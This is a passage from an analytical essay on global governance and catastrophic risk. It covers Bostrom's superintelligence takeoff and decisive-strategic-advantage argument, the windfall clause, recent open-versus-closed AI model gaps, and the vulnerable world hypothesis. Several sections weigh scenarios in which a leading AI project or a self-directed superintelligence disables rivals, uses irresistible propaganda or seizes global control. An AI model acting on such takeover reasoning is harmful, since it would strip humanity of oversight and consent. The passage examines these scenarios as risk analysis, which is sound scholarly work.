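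Most of Hughes's evidence was about existing institutions that lacked power. The United Nations had a sensible plan for preparing for disasters but couldn't make any country follow it. After China tried to conceal the SARS outbreak, the World Health Organization wanted countries to report new epidemics within 24 hours, but it couldn't enforce this. Before the invasion of Iraq, officials had discussed backing weapons inspectors with 50,000 international troops. Hughes pointed out that the inspectors would have found nothing, while the war had cost about a trillion dollars. He wanted a standing UN army, international police who could pursue people breaking treaties on biological weapons or nanotechnology, and licences and location tracking for machines that print DNA.

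Hughes also claimed that having no government in Somalia hurt the average person more than the worst excesses of Stalin's regime. That is hard to accept, given that Caplan's chapter estimates that the Soviets killed about 20 million civilians. It is also the wrong comparison, because Somalia lacked a national government, and Caplan and Somin wanted to keep national governments. Hughes's examples of weak enforcement are much better, because they show people suffering now from too little coordination, while a world tyranny is hypothetical.

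Hughes estimated that between a quarter and a half of the world's people lived under some form of authoritarian rule, so a representative world body would have to include "extremely odious regimes". He wanted to support democracy in those countries and expected it to come in due course. Somin could reply that the powers Hughes wanted should wait until those countries were democratic. Caplan would have objected even to the first steps, because he thought a world environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy and could grow into a full political union.

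Bostrom had never denied the dangers, and his 2005 note had made much the same point as Caplan and Somin about the lack of an outside world. He differed from Caplan on the alternative. In correspondence that Caplan reported in a footnote, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does, because without it, whoever made a breakthrough in nanotechnology or artificial intelligence might use it to subjugate everyone else.

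Two readers of Caplan's 2005 preview argued over whether a planned democratic world government would last. James wrote that governments already ignore their constitutions and would do so more readily if their subjects couldn't leave. Herb Kahler replied that a world government would have no foreign enemy, and that would-be dictators rely on foreign enemies to justify seizing extraordinary powers.

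Caplan replied to Bostrom that any world government would begin as a democracy and that the danger lay in what it became later. His table gives a 25% risk if countries unite and 0.1% if they don't. But the 0.1% applies only if the number of countries never falls, so it leaves out the conquest that Bostrom was worried about. A fair comparison would also include the chance that somebody would seize the world if nobody had united it first. Caplan thought this was very unlikely, because modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. That is reasonable for an ordinary invention, which rivals can steal or copy within a few years. It is less reassuring for machines that build more of themselves, since in Gubrud's arms race a lead of one hour was enough for a sixteenfold advantage.

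## Superintelligence, 2014: decisive strategic advantage and the common good principle

Caplan doubted that anyone could keep a technological breakthrough to themselves for long enough to seize the world. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that with artificial intelligence a few months might be long enough. He used "superintelligence" to mean a mind far more capable than any human mind at almost everything. In 2005 he had expected a singleton to form eventually, one way or another. The book describes how one might form less than a year after the first machine about as intelligent as a person.

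The argument starts with how quickly machines would improve and how far ahead this would put the leading project. Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He thought the first project to build a superintelligence might well gain one, and would then probably use it to form a singleton.

### How a short lead could become a large one

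Bostrom called the change from roughly human ability to radical superintelligence the "takeoff". A slow one would last decades or centuries, which would leave time for treaties and new institutions. A moderate one would take months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He couldn't rule out a slow takeoff but thought the others more likely, and gave his reasons with a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

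Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low once a machine reached human level. Its owners could buy more computers and run more copies, and a machine that understood what it read could quickly absorb the contents of the internet. Effort would also rise, because success attracts money and researchers. Most of the effort would come from the machine after a point he called the "crossover".

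In one of Bostrom's illustrations, people outside the system supply a constant effort *c*, and a system of capability *I* becomes easier to improve as it gets more capable. Before the crossover, its capability grows at a rate of *cI* and doubles every 18 months. After the crossover, the system's own capability adds to the effort, so the rate becomes (*c* + *I*)*I* and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Within 18 months of the crossover, the system is a thousand times more capable. The equation then gives an infinite value, so growth would have to reach physical limits first.

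Suppose a rival follows the same curve six months behind. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is 26% more capable than the rival. When the leader reaches a thousand times the crossover level, the rival is still at less than four times that level, and the leader is about 260 times as capable.

That enormous gap depends on the assumption that smarter systems are easier to improve. If recalcitrance stayed constant and the machine supplied all the effort, growth would be exponential and the ratio between the two projects would never change. The leader would stay 26% ahead with a doubling time of 18 months, and 64 times ahead with a doubling time of one month, so fast growth alone could also produce a huge lead. Bostrom offered his curves only as illustrations and admitted that nobody knew how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level machine.

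He also described a year-long takeoff, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover. He thought the leading project could then disable the rival and make its control permanent.

### How long leaders have stayed ahead

To find out what leads are realistic, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the Cold War superpowers had raced to develop.

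| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
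| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

(Bostrom's own table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, when a test got part of its energy from fusion, but his gap of 36 months fits the full design of 1955.)

Bostrom concluded that the leading project is typically a few months to a few years ahead. In a fast takeoff, it would then almost certainly finish before any other project had started its own takeoff. In a slow one, several projects would probably go through the takeoff at the same time. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

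Six cases from one rivalry are a small sample, and the gaps were all either four months or less, or three years or more. Spying and published research helped many of the followers. Secrecy sometimes preserves a lead, though. British intelligence had discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of Finney's privacy tools, by the early 1970s, several years before academics published it, but this didn't give Britain control of anything. A lead of months or years is decisive only if the technology gives its owner enormous power before others catch up, so Bostrom's argument depends almost entirely on the speed of the takeoff.

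### Would the leader use it?

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bostrom thought that it may have had a decisive military advantage, or could have obtained one. It could have threatened or bombed any country that tried to build its own bomb, a policy that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated. It is doubtful that this would have worked. Lumifer, a commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities might only have provoked Stalin into taking the rest of Europe.

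In 1946 the United States proposed a gentler approach, the Baruch Plan. The country would have given up its nuclear monopoly, and a United Nations agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. He rejected the plan, and the arms race followed.

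The plan is the closest governments have come to the kind of enforcer Bostrom's arms-race argument calls for. It failed even though the country with the lead had proposed it, because an authority strong enough to stop Soviet cheating would also have been strong enough to act against Soviet interests. Bostrom drew a lesson about trust from this, and added that when Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, since the Americans wouldn't even share their milking technology.

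Bostrom listed several reasons why people who could seize the world might not. Most people won't bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Some follow moral rules whatever the payoff. Revolutions often don't turn out as their leaders promised. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 can disenfranchise the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Conquering the world with atomic bombs would also have killed an enormous number of people.

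A superintelligent machine might have none of these reasons to hold back. It could be indifferent to risk, see the consequences more clearly, and have no fellow conspirators. This argument is persuasive for a machine that pursues its own goals, but less so for a government or company whose machine obeys it, since the people in charge would still have moral scruples and distrust each other. The main change for them would be that taking control could require less effort and do less harm. Bostrom imagined a country that could disarm every other at the press of a button, without hurting anyone.

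Bostrom also imagined a leader that used extremely effective propaganda to persuade other nations to disarm. If the leader intended to benefit everyone and set up a fair and representative world government, he wasn't sure there would be "even a cogent moral objection". An obvious objection is that people who disarm because a superior mind has designed propaganda they can't resist have not consented in the usual sense, and nobody would be left to compel the leader to keep its promise of representation.

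### One power or many

Bostrom thought a singleton could achieve a great deal with surprisingly little technology. He defined a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", the level of capability at which a patient singleton that understood existential risk and had no opponents could eventually settle much of the accessible universe. He thought humanity passed this level long ago, perhaps even in the Stone Age. A wise singleton with today's technology could postpone dangerous inventions for as long as it liked while it improved its education and decision-making. Natural disasters are rare enough that it would have time for this. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's next summary, includes his estimate that the resources within reach could support at least 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives.

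The threshold explains why Bostrom valued coordination so highly. If he was right, humanity already has the technology it needs and lacks only unity and wisdom. But Caplan and Hanson had doubted that a real singleton would be wise, and the threshold can't help anyone estimate how likely that is, because its definition assumes a wise singleton.

The alternative was a multipolar world, with several superintelligent powers. Bostrom repeated his earlier fear that competition would eliminate whatever makes life worth living, and added an economic argument. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, because engines did their work more cheaply. If machines could do all human work, wages could fall below what people need to survive. People who owned capital might become very rich, and so might people whose governments taxed the machines' owners and shared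 the money. But software can copy itself in minutes, so the population of digital workers might soon grow until each earned only enough to cover its running costs.

He also doubted that such a world would stay divided. Suppose two powers complete the takeoff three days apart, and machines then do research a thousand times faster than people. Those three days would equal about eight years of human research, which might be enough for a decisive lead in the next important technology. The advantage would disappear if spying sped up as much as research. The powers might also unite by treaty, or one might grow because its digital staff never put their own interests first.

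Bostrom quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who pointed out that a state could staff its entire police force and army with copies of one carefully tested mind. It could replace each copy after a short time, before its views could change, and could assign one to watch each resident. The same force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Caplan thought totalitarian governments had ended because new leaders stopped believing in the system, and such a force would solve that problem.

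Bostrom also thought that governments that took superintelligence seriously could watch the few best-funded projects fairly easily. To stop all unauthorised work, they would need to watch many more people, because AI research, as he saw it in 2014, required only a personal computer. They could identify most of the capable researchers from their publications and contacts, and reliable lie detectors would help to uncover secret projects. Even a cooperative international project might have to isolate its scientists from the rest of the world. The leading projects now need huge data centres, which are easier to find than a programmer at home.

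### The common good principle and the windfall clause

Bostrom wanted AI developers to commit in advance to what he called the common good principle, under which they would create superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He argued on moral grounds that building such a machine endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to it, so everyone should at least share the benefits.

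Bostrom thought self-interest also supported the common good principle. If every project promised to share the benefits, coming second would be less frightening, and developers would have less reason to neglect safety in order to win. The universe also seems to contain more than one unclaimed galaxy per person, and most people would rather be certain of one galaxy than have a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion. An equal share wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to be the richest person alive, or a utilitarian who thinks a billion galaxies full of happy people are a billion times better than one. Bostrom favoured making the promise early, before anyone knew who would win.

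The common good principle does not specify who decides which ideals are widely shared. It also restricts how a winner may use its power but not how much it may have, so a project could sincerely accept the principle and still plan to form a singleton.

Bostrom suggested a "windfall clause" as a concrete form of the principle. A company could promise that any profit above a very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year, would go to all of humanity. At Oxford, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) developed this into a sliding scale in *The Windfall Clause*. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's total output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%.

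In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

The promise would cost little when the company made it. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1% chance of such profits, payments that continued forever, and a discount rate of about 10% a year. They put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor had given in cash in 2015. A rate of exactly 10% gives roughly $1 billion, so they seem to have used one nearer 11%. A large technology company could afford either sum. They also argued that American law would allow the promise, since courts judge such a decision by what directors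 could reasonably expect when they made it. For example, Facebook's decision to grant Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005 was reasonable at the time, even though the options eventually brought him more than $5 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxes might be better overall, but a company can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money can cross borders. They also worried that companies would find loopholes or refuse to pay, and admitted that careful drafting couldn't prevent a refusal.

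A court can enforce the clause against a company that is merely very rich, but a company with a decisive strategic advantage would be stronger than the court. The problem is worse in Bostrom's version for countries, under which a country would share any output above 90% of the world's total. A country that produced that much would pay only if it wanted to. The clause is therefore useful if AI makes somebody extremely wealthy but leaves governments in charge, but it adds little more than a moral promise in the scenario that most of Bostrom's book is about.

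### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson had already attacked the idea of a runaway leader in late 2008, when he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought one project might build a machine that improved itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours.

Hanson thought this very unlikely, because innovations leak. Farming and industry had each made economies grow much faster, but neighbours copied the methods, bought the products and hired people who knew how to make them. He expected AI to improve in the same way, through many small advances by many groups. A project that kept everything secret would have to do for itself what its rivals could buy from one another. KatjaGrace quotes his recollection that, in nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable overall design do hugely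 better than another, and that getting many details right mattered more.

Yudkowsky replied that economic growth had never redesigned inventors' brains, whereas an AI could redesign itself and then use the better version for the next redesign. His favourite example was human evolution. Fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had produced a species that took over the planet, and chimpanzees could neither copy those changes nor trade for them. He also expected AI projects to share less than Hanson did, because what one system had learned might be useless to a system with a different design.

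The human example is less one-sided than Yudkowsky thought, because much of what separates people from chimpanzees is the ability to learn from each other, which is Hanson's kind of sharing. Later events partly support both men. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, made a huge difference, contrary to Hanson's experience. But Google researchers published it in 2017, and every serious competitor adopted it.

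In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's summary, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano quantified the objection. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world, and argued that it would usually gain more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. Another reader, diegocaleiro, replied that a project needn't outproduce everyone if it could steal from them or disable their armies. Christiano thought a company that suddenly became dominant was more likely to have its assets confiscated.

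Katja Grace also pointed out that machines could become more capable than all of humanity without anybody ruling the world, if different people and organisations controlled different copies. Bostrom's argument can easily obscure this possibility.

### How far ahead are today's leaders?

Most measurements of the lead compare "closed" models, which companies let people use but not copy, with "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

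The gap is larger on other tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not. Leads can also shrink quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, shows the gap falling from almost ten months around December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months.

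On the general indexes, even the best free model is only about four months behind the leader, so the runner-up among public models can't be further behind than that. Bostrom's table shows similar gaps for satellites and long-range missiles. The gap in capability is also small. Epoch AI compares it to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which would not have been enough to let anyone take over the world.

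Some of the narrowing comes from companies giving their work away, which fits Hanson's view better than Bostrom's. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, can reach far more users by releasing a model than by running it only on its own computers. A company that is behind has a good reason to release its models, but the leader doesn't, and may stop selling its best model if that model becomes valuable enough to keep for itself.

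The public figures also leave out any models that companies haven't released. If the leading companies' unreleased models are much stronger, open-weight developers are further behind than the tests suggest. But that wouldn't put any one company far ahead unless its closest competitors had nothing similar.

A short lead could still matter if progress became much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months.

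In Bostrom's terms, such machines would supply much of the optimisation power. But this is a forecast, so it doesn't show that the crossover has happened or is near. It also leaves open whether progress would speed up for one company or for the whole industry. If everyone speeds up tenfold, a three-month lead equals 30 months of progress at the old pace, but the followers still reach the same point three months later.

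In Bostrom's one-year takeoff, a project with a three-month lead would reach strong superintelligence just as its rival reached the crossover. It would then have three months before the rival caught up. That lead would be decisive only if the project was willing to attack or disable its competitors during those months, and if their governments, which would still have nuclear weapons, could not stop it.

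## The vulnerable world hypothesis: the argument that one invention could end civilization

The danger in *Superintelligence* was that one project might get too far ahead of everyone else. Four years later, in 2018, Bostrom posted *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2019. In it, he considered what would happen if an invention gave ordinary people too much destructive power, or gave governments too strong a reason to use the power they had. He wanted the argument to cover any dangerous technology, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

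Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way of putting them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. The rest have been shades of grey, which *How vulnerable is the world?*, a popular version of the argument by Bostrom and van der Merwe, describes as a mix of good and bad whose net effect is hard to estimate. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Inventions have ruined societies that didn't make them, as European ships and weapons did in the Americas, but humanity as a whole has not yet drawn a black ball. Bostrom attributed this to luck, since people have never been especially careful about what they invent.

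### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

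Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. Few physicists would agree to stop publishing if he didn't tell them why, but telling them why would spread the secret. In reality, he and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, and the American government built the bomb. In Bostrom's story, the government might try to ban nuclear physics instead. It would have to close university departments without explaining why, and the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason.

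Some physicists would guess the secret, and sooner or later one would reveal it. Bostrom and two co-authors had earlier named a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each act alone, someone will probably act, even if most of them think it unwise. If 500 physicists knew the secret and each had a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of keeping it would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

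The government could also restrict the bomb's materials by banning glass and seizing batteries, though it couldn't get rid of metal. The public would probably support this after a few cities had been destroyed. Bostrom imagined paid informers, police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and perhaps execution on the spot for owning forbidden materials. Even in this optimistic scenario, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In his pessimistic scenario, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb, but people remember how to make one, and the danger returns as soon as their descendants relearn how to make glass and electricity.

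Nobody can make a bomb this way, but the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), argued that this wasn't obvious beforehand. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima would have sounded just as absurd a few decades earlier, since it worked by pushing two lumps of inert material together very fast. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and was chief of staff of the American armed forces, was sure it would never go off. Nielsen also estimated that the energy in a thousand tons of TNT would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. But the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, largely because the bomb material is hard to produce.

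Nielsen argued that nuclear explosions could be that easy to make without nature ever having produced one by accident, because natural processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the physics can look for the dangerous ones. To show that real chemistry allows something similar, he imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants might never have seen a fire, because ordinary fires go out in carbon dioxide. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so once their chemists had learned to make oxygen and a strong spark, anyone could set the whole planet alight. The example shows that people can live in a vulnerable world for a long time without suspecting it, though it gives no reason to think that Earth is one.

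### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
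- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when governments think their vital security is at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely for money, power, status or convenience. There are also a few people, whom Bostrom called the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

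International relations scholars use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers states' incomplete control over individuals, since even well-run countries don't prevent every murder. Countries survive this because a murderer usually kills very few people. The apocalyptic residual is a more formal name for the people Anders Sandberg had called "crazies" on the Extropians list in 1998.

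Bostrom defined "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP lasting over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. The First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War together killed less than half that share of the population. In the Great Depression, world output fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

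Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic preventive measures. He defined a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes. He thought even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could stop the occasional destruction of whole regions. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but it also makes the disaster harder to weigh against tyranny, because humanity could recover from losing 15% of its people but not from a permanent world tyranny.

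Civilisation could survive even if the hypothesis is true, because the world might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time, or somebody might invent a good enough defence to close the vulnerability. Bostrom counted ideas, ideologies and ways of organising people as technologies, along with machines, so a black ball could be any of these.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorted vulnerabilities by who would cause the disaster and why, because different causes need different remedies.

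"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilisation. A more destructive technology can qualify even if it is harder to use. If five fairly skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, terrorist groups would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a disease that killed billions, one group's success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

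Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. If each could kill a million people, fewer than one in six would have to succeed to reach the 15% threshold. They wouldn't have to cooperate or even know about each other. He gave no calculation for the one-in-a-million figure, but he noted that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

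A "safe first strike", which Bostrom classed as Type-2a, doesn't require anyone with such unusual motives. During the Cold War, each superpower came to believe it could retaliate after a surprise attack, mainly because the other side couldn't find its missile submarines. Bostrom imagined a world in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a wide area, and nobody could detect a launch in time. Whoever struck first would destroy the other side and survive fairly well. Two governments that both wanted peace could still attack out of fear, much as in Gubrud's nanotechnology race. Better policing at home would do little to solve this problem, because it lies in the incentives of a few powerful actors.

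This case is less imaginary than easy nukes. Bostrom quoted a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for a time the navy had known exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Researchers disagree about how lucky the world was to avoid nuclear war. Bostrom cited one estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding it, but also the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the risk was always very low.

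Bostrom's Type-2b example is "worse global warming", a disaster that no single government or terrorist could cause. He supposed that the climate was several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that temperatures were going to rise by 15 or 20°C where the usual forecast was about 3°C. Fossil fuels might also be cheaper and clean energy more expensive. Each person who drove a car would do almost no damage, but billions of people would have a reason to keep driving. (Bostrom conceded that complex life might never have evolved on so sensitive a planet. He suggested that a useful industrial chemical with delayed effects on the climate would be a more realistic example.)

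A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology that could end civilization by accident. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, and at most 8 million. It released the energy of 15 million tons, because a form of lithium that they had assumed wouldn't contribute to the explosion did. In 1942, Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations had shown that it wouldn't. Bostrom pointed out that scientists could have made a similar mistake in those calculations.

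Bostrom didn't think that igniting the atmosphere would have been a pure accident. If the calculations had left a 1% chance of it, and ten more years of study could have settled the question, the Americans might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. He classed this as a coordination failure, along with the safe first strike and a race to build superintelligence in which stopping to make a machine safe means losing the lead. His example of a pure accident, which he called Type-0, was "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment creates an exotic form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. The planet is destroyed even though everybody had agreed that the experiment was worth doing.

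That last case fits awkwardly with the hypothesis, which is about disasters that happen unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic condition. By Bostrom's definition, the people who cause a Type-0 disaster would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated. A world government might make the same mistake, so such accidents are a reason for more careful science but add little to the case for stronger authority.

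### Stopping research or changing people

Bostrom listed four ways to protect a vulnerable world:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that there is no longer a large population with the usual human range of them.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

He believed that only policing and governance could offer general protection, and he supported this in large part by arguing that the alternatives would fail.

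Bostrom defined technology so broadly that stopping it completely would mean ending almost all inventive work everywhere. He thought this was unrealistic, and that it would be an existential catastrophe if it succeeded, because humanity would stagnate permanently. But he favoured giving up some especially dangerous research, such as laser isotope separation, which enriches uranium with lasers. Any enrichment method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes it easier to produce bomb material, and he didn't think slightly cheaper nuclear power was worth that risk.

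The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since approved a laser enrichment plant in Kentucky that will recover uranium from old stockpiles (*NRC Licenses World's First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant*, 2026). The plant itself isn't much of a threat, but a successful industry would probably encourage other countries to develop laser enrichment. The decision also fits Bostrom's 2002 warning that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential.

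Bostrom argued that changing enough people's motives to halve the apocalyptic residual would reduce the danger by much less than half, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. One might be enough if a single person could kill billions, but it might take thousands if each could kill only a few hundred thousand. He suggested treating each power of ten as about equally likely, so that the number is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000.

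Halving the number of attackers moves it down by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty covers *k* powers of ten, the chance of disaster falls by

0.30 / *k*.

That is 10 percentage points if *k* is 3 and 5 points if *k* is 6. Suppose the residual shrinks from 8,000 people to 4,000, and all of them attack.

| Attackers needed to devastate civilisation | *k* | Chance of disaster with 8,000 | Chance of disaster with 4,000 |
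|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 10,000 | 3 | 97% | 87% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 6 | 65% | 60% |

The benefit could be even smaller. If no black ball required more than 1,000 attackers, cutting the number of possible attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would make no difference to whether a disaster happens. But the calculation ignores how soon it would happen. If one attacker is enough and each possible attacker has a 1% chance of striking in any year, the average wait is about ten years with ten possible attackers and about twenty with five. Bostrom valued extra time to prepare defences, so reducing the residual may be more useful than it appears from his figures.

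Bostrom thought changing people's motives would be more useful when only a few people have the technology. At first, perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories could use a biological black ball, and employers could screen them. The ability to launch a safe first strike would also be much less alarming if the governments involved felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

Changing the motives of billions of ordinary people would be far harder. Bostrom imagined an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He guessed that a saving of less than 1% might tempt half the population. If people became so much more altruistic that it took a saving of 2% to tempt half of them, this would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1% and 2%.

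Bostrom also found gaps in several narrower measures. A government can keep a discovery secret, but scientists elsewhere may make it again. It can control rare materials, but not ones already in every home. Punishment wouldn't deter the apocalyptic residual, and one cautious laboratory achieves little if careless ones soon follow.

### Differential technological development

Even if most technologies will arrive eventually, people may still be able to influence the order in which they arrive. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 as "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, drugs and sensors to arrive before new weapons.

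The order matters because the risk from a dangerous technology accumulates until somebody develops a defence. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% each month, the total is about 30% when the defence takes three years and about 11% when it takes one. Bostrom also used this point to answer scientists who say that if they don't build something, somebody else will. If their work doesn't change when a discovery happens, they are wasting time and money, and if it does, they might bring the danger forward by long enough to matter.

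In the original urn metaphor, nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it, so nobody can choose a safer order. Bostrom therefore suggested giving the balls different textures that offer clues about their colours. He also imagined elastic bands between some balls, so that pulling out one drags others along, and a crowd grabbing at the balls instead of one person drawing carefully.

A commenter on *the vulnerable world hypothesis by bostrom*, a LessWrong post about the draft, suggested that drawing some white balls should lighten the ones still in the urn. For instance, a century of medical progress has lowered the risk of a pandemic caused by people. This is a bigger change to the metaphor than Bostrom's, because with fixed colours, anyone who keeps drawing will eventually draw any black ball in the urn. If protective inventions can lighten that ball first, continued progress might be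 safer than the metaphor suggests.

Choosing the order in which to develop technologies requires good forecasts, and Bostrom's own list shows how hard forecasting can be. In 2002 he thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it could help people develop defences against nanotechnology quickly, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. By 2019 he was using a race to superintelligence as an example of a vulnerability. The two views are compatible, but anyone who hurried to follow the earlier advice might have made the race worse. The 2002 list of technologies worth pursuing "as vigorously as possible" also included surveillance.

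*Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues including Anders Sandberg, later turned the principle into advice for regulators and research funders. They thought it might be especially useful for synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Their model is clean energy, where governments have promoted low-emission technologies that can replace more harmful ones. The precedent is helpful, but those governments could already see which technologies were causing the damage, whereas with a black ball they would have to choose before the damage occurred.

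Nielsen asked who would pay for safety. Safety is a public good, so markets supply too little of it, and he thought Bostrom hadn't explained how to change that. One option he discussed was a tax on technologies that harm third parties, similar to a carbon tax. He acknowledged that future harms are harder to tax than past ones.

### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom called it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thought it would be unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

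The hypothesis is easier to defend than it may sound, because it has no deadline and covers every technology that people might ever develop. Suppose each major invention has a one in a thousand chance of being a black ball. People would then have about a 90% chance of making a hundred such inventions safely, but a 63% chance of drawing at least one black ball in the next thousand. A good record therefore gives some reassurance about the next few inventions, but much less about all the inventions people might ever make.

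Humanity's survival so far is also only weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low, because nobody would be left to observe an extinction. Bostrom made this point in 2002, but it applies less to disasters at the 15% threshold, since most people would have survived one and would know that it had happened. The absence of such a disaster from recorded history is therefore some evidence that the risk of one is low.

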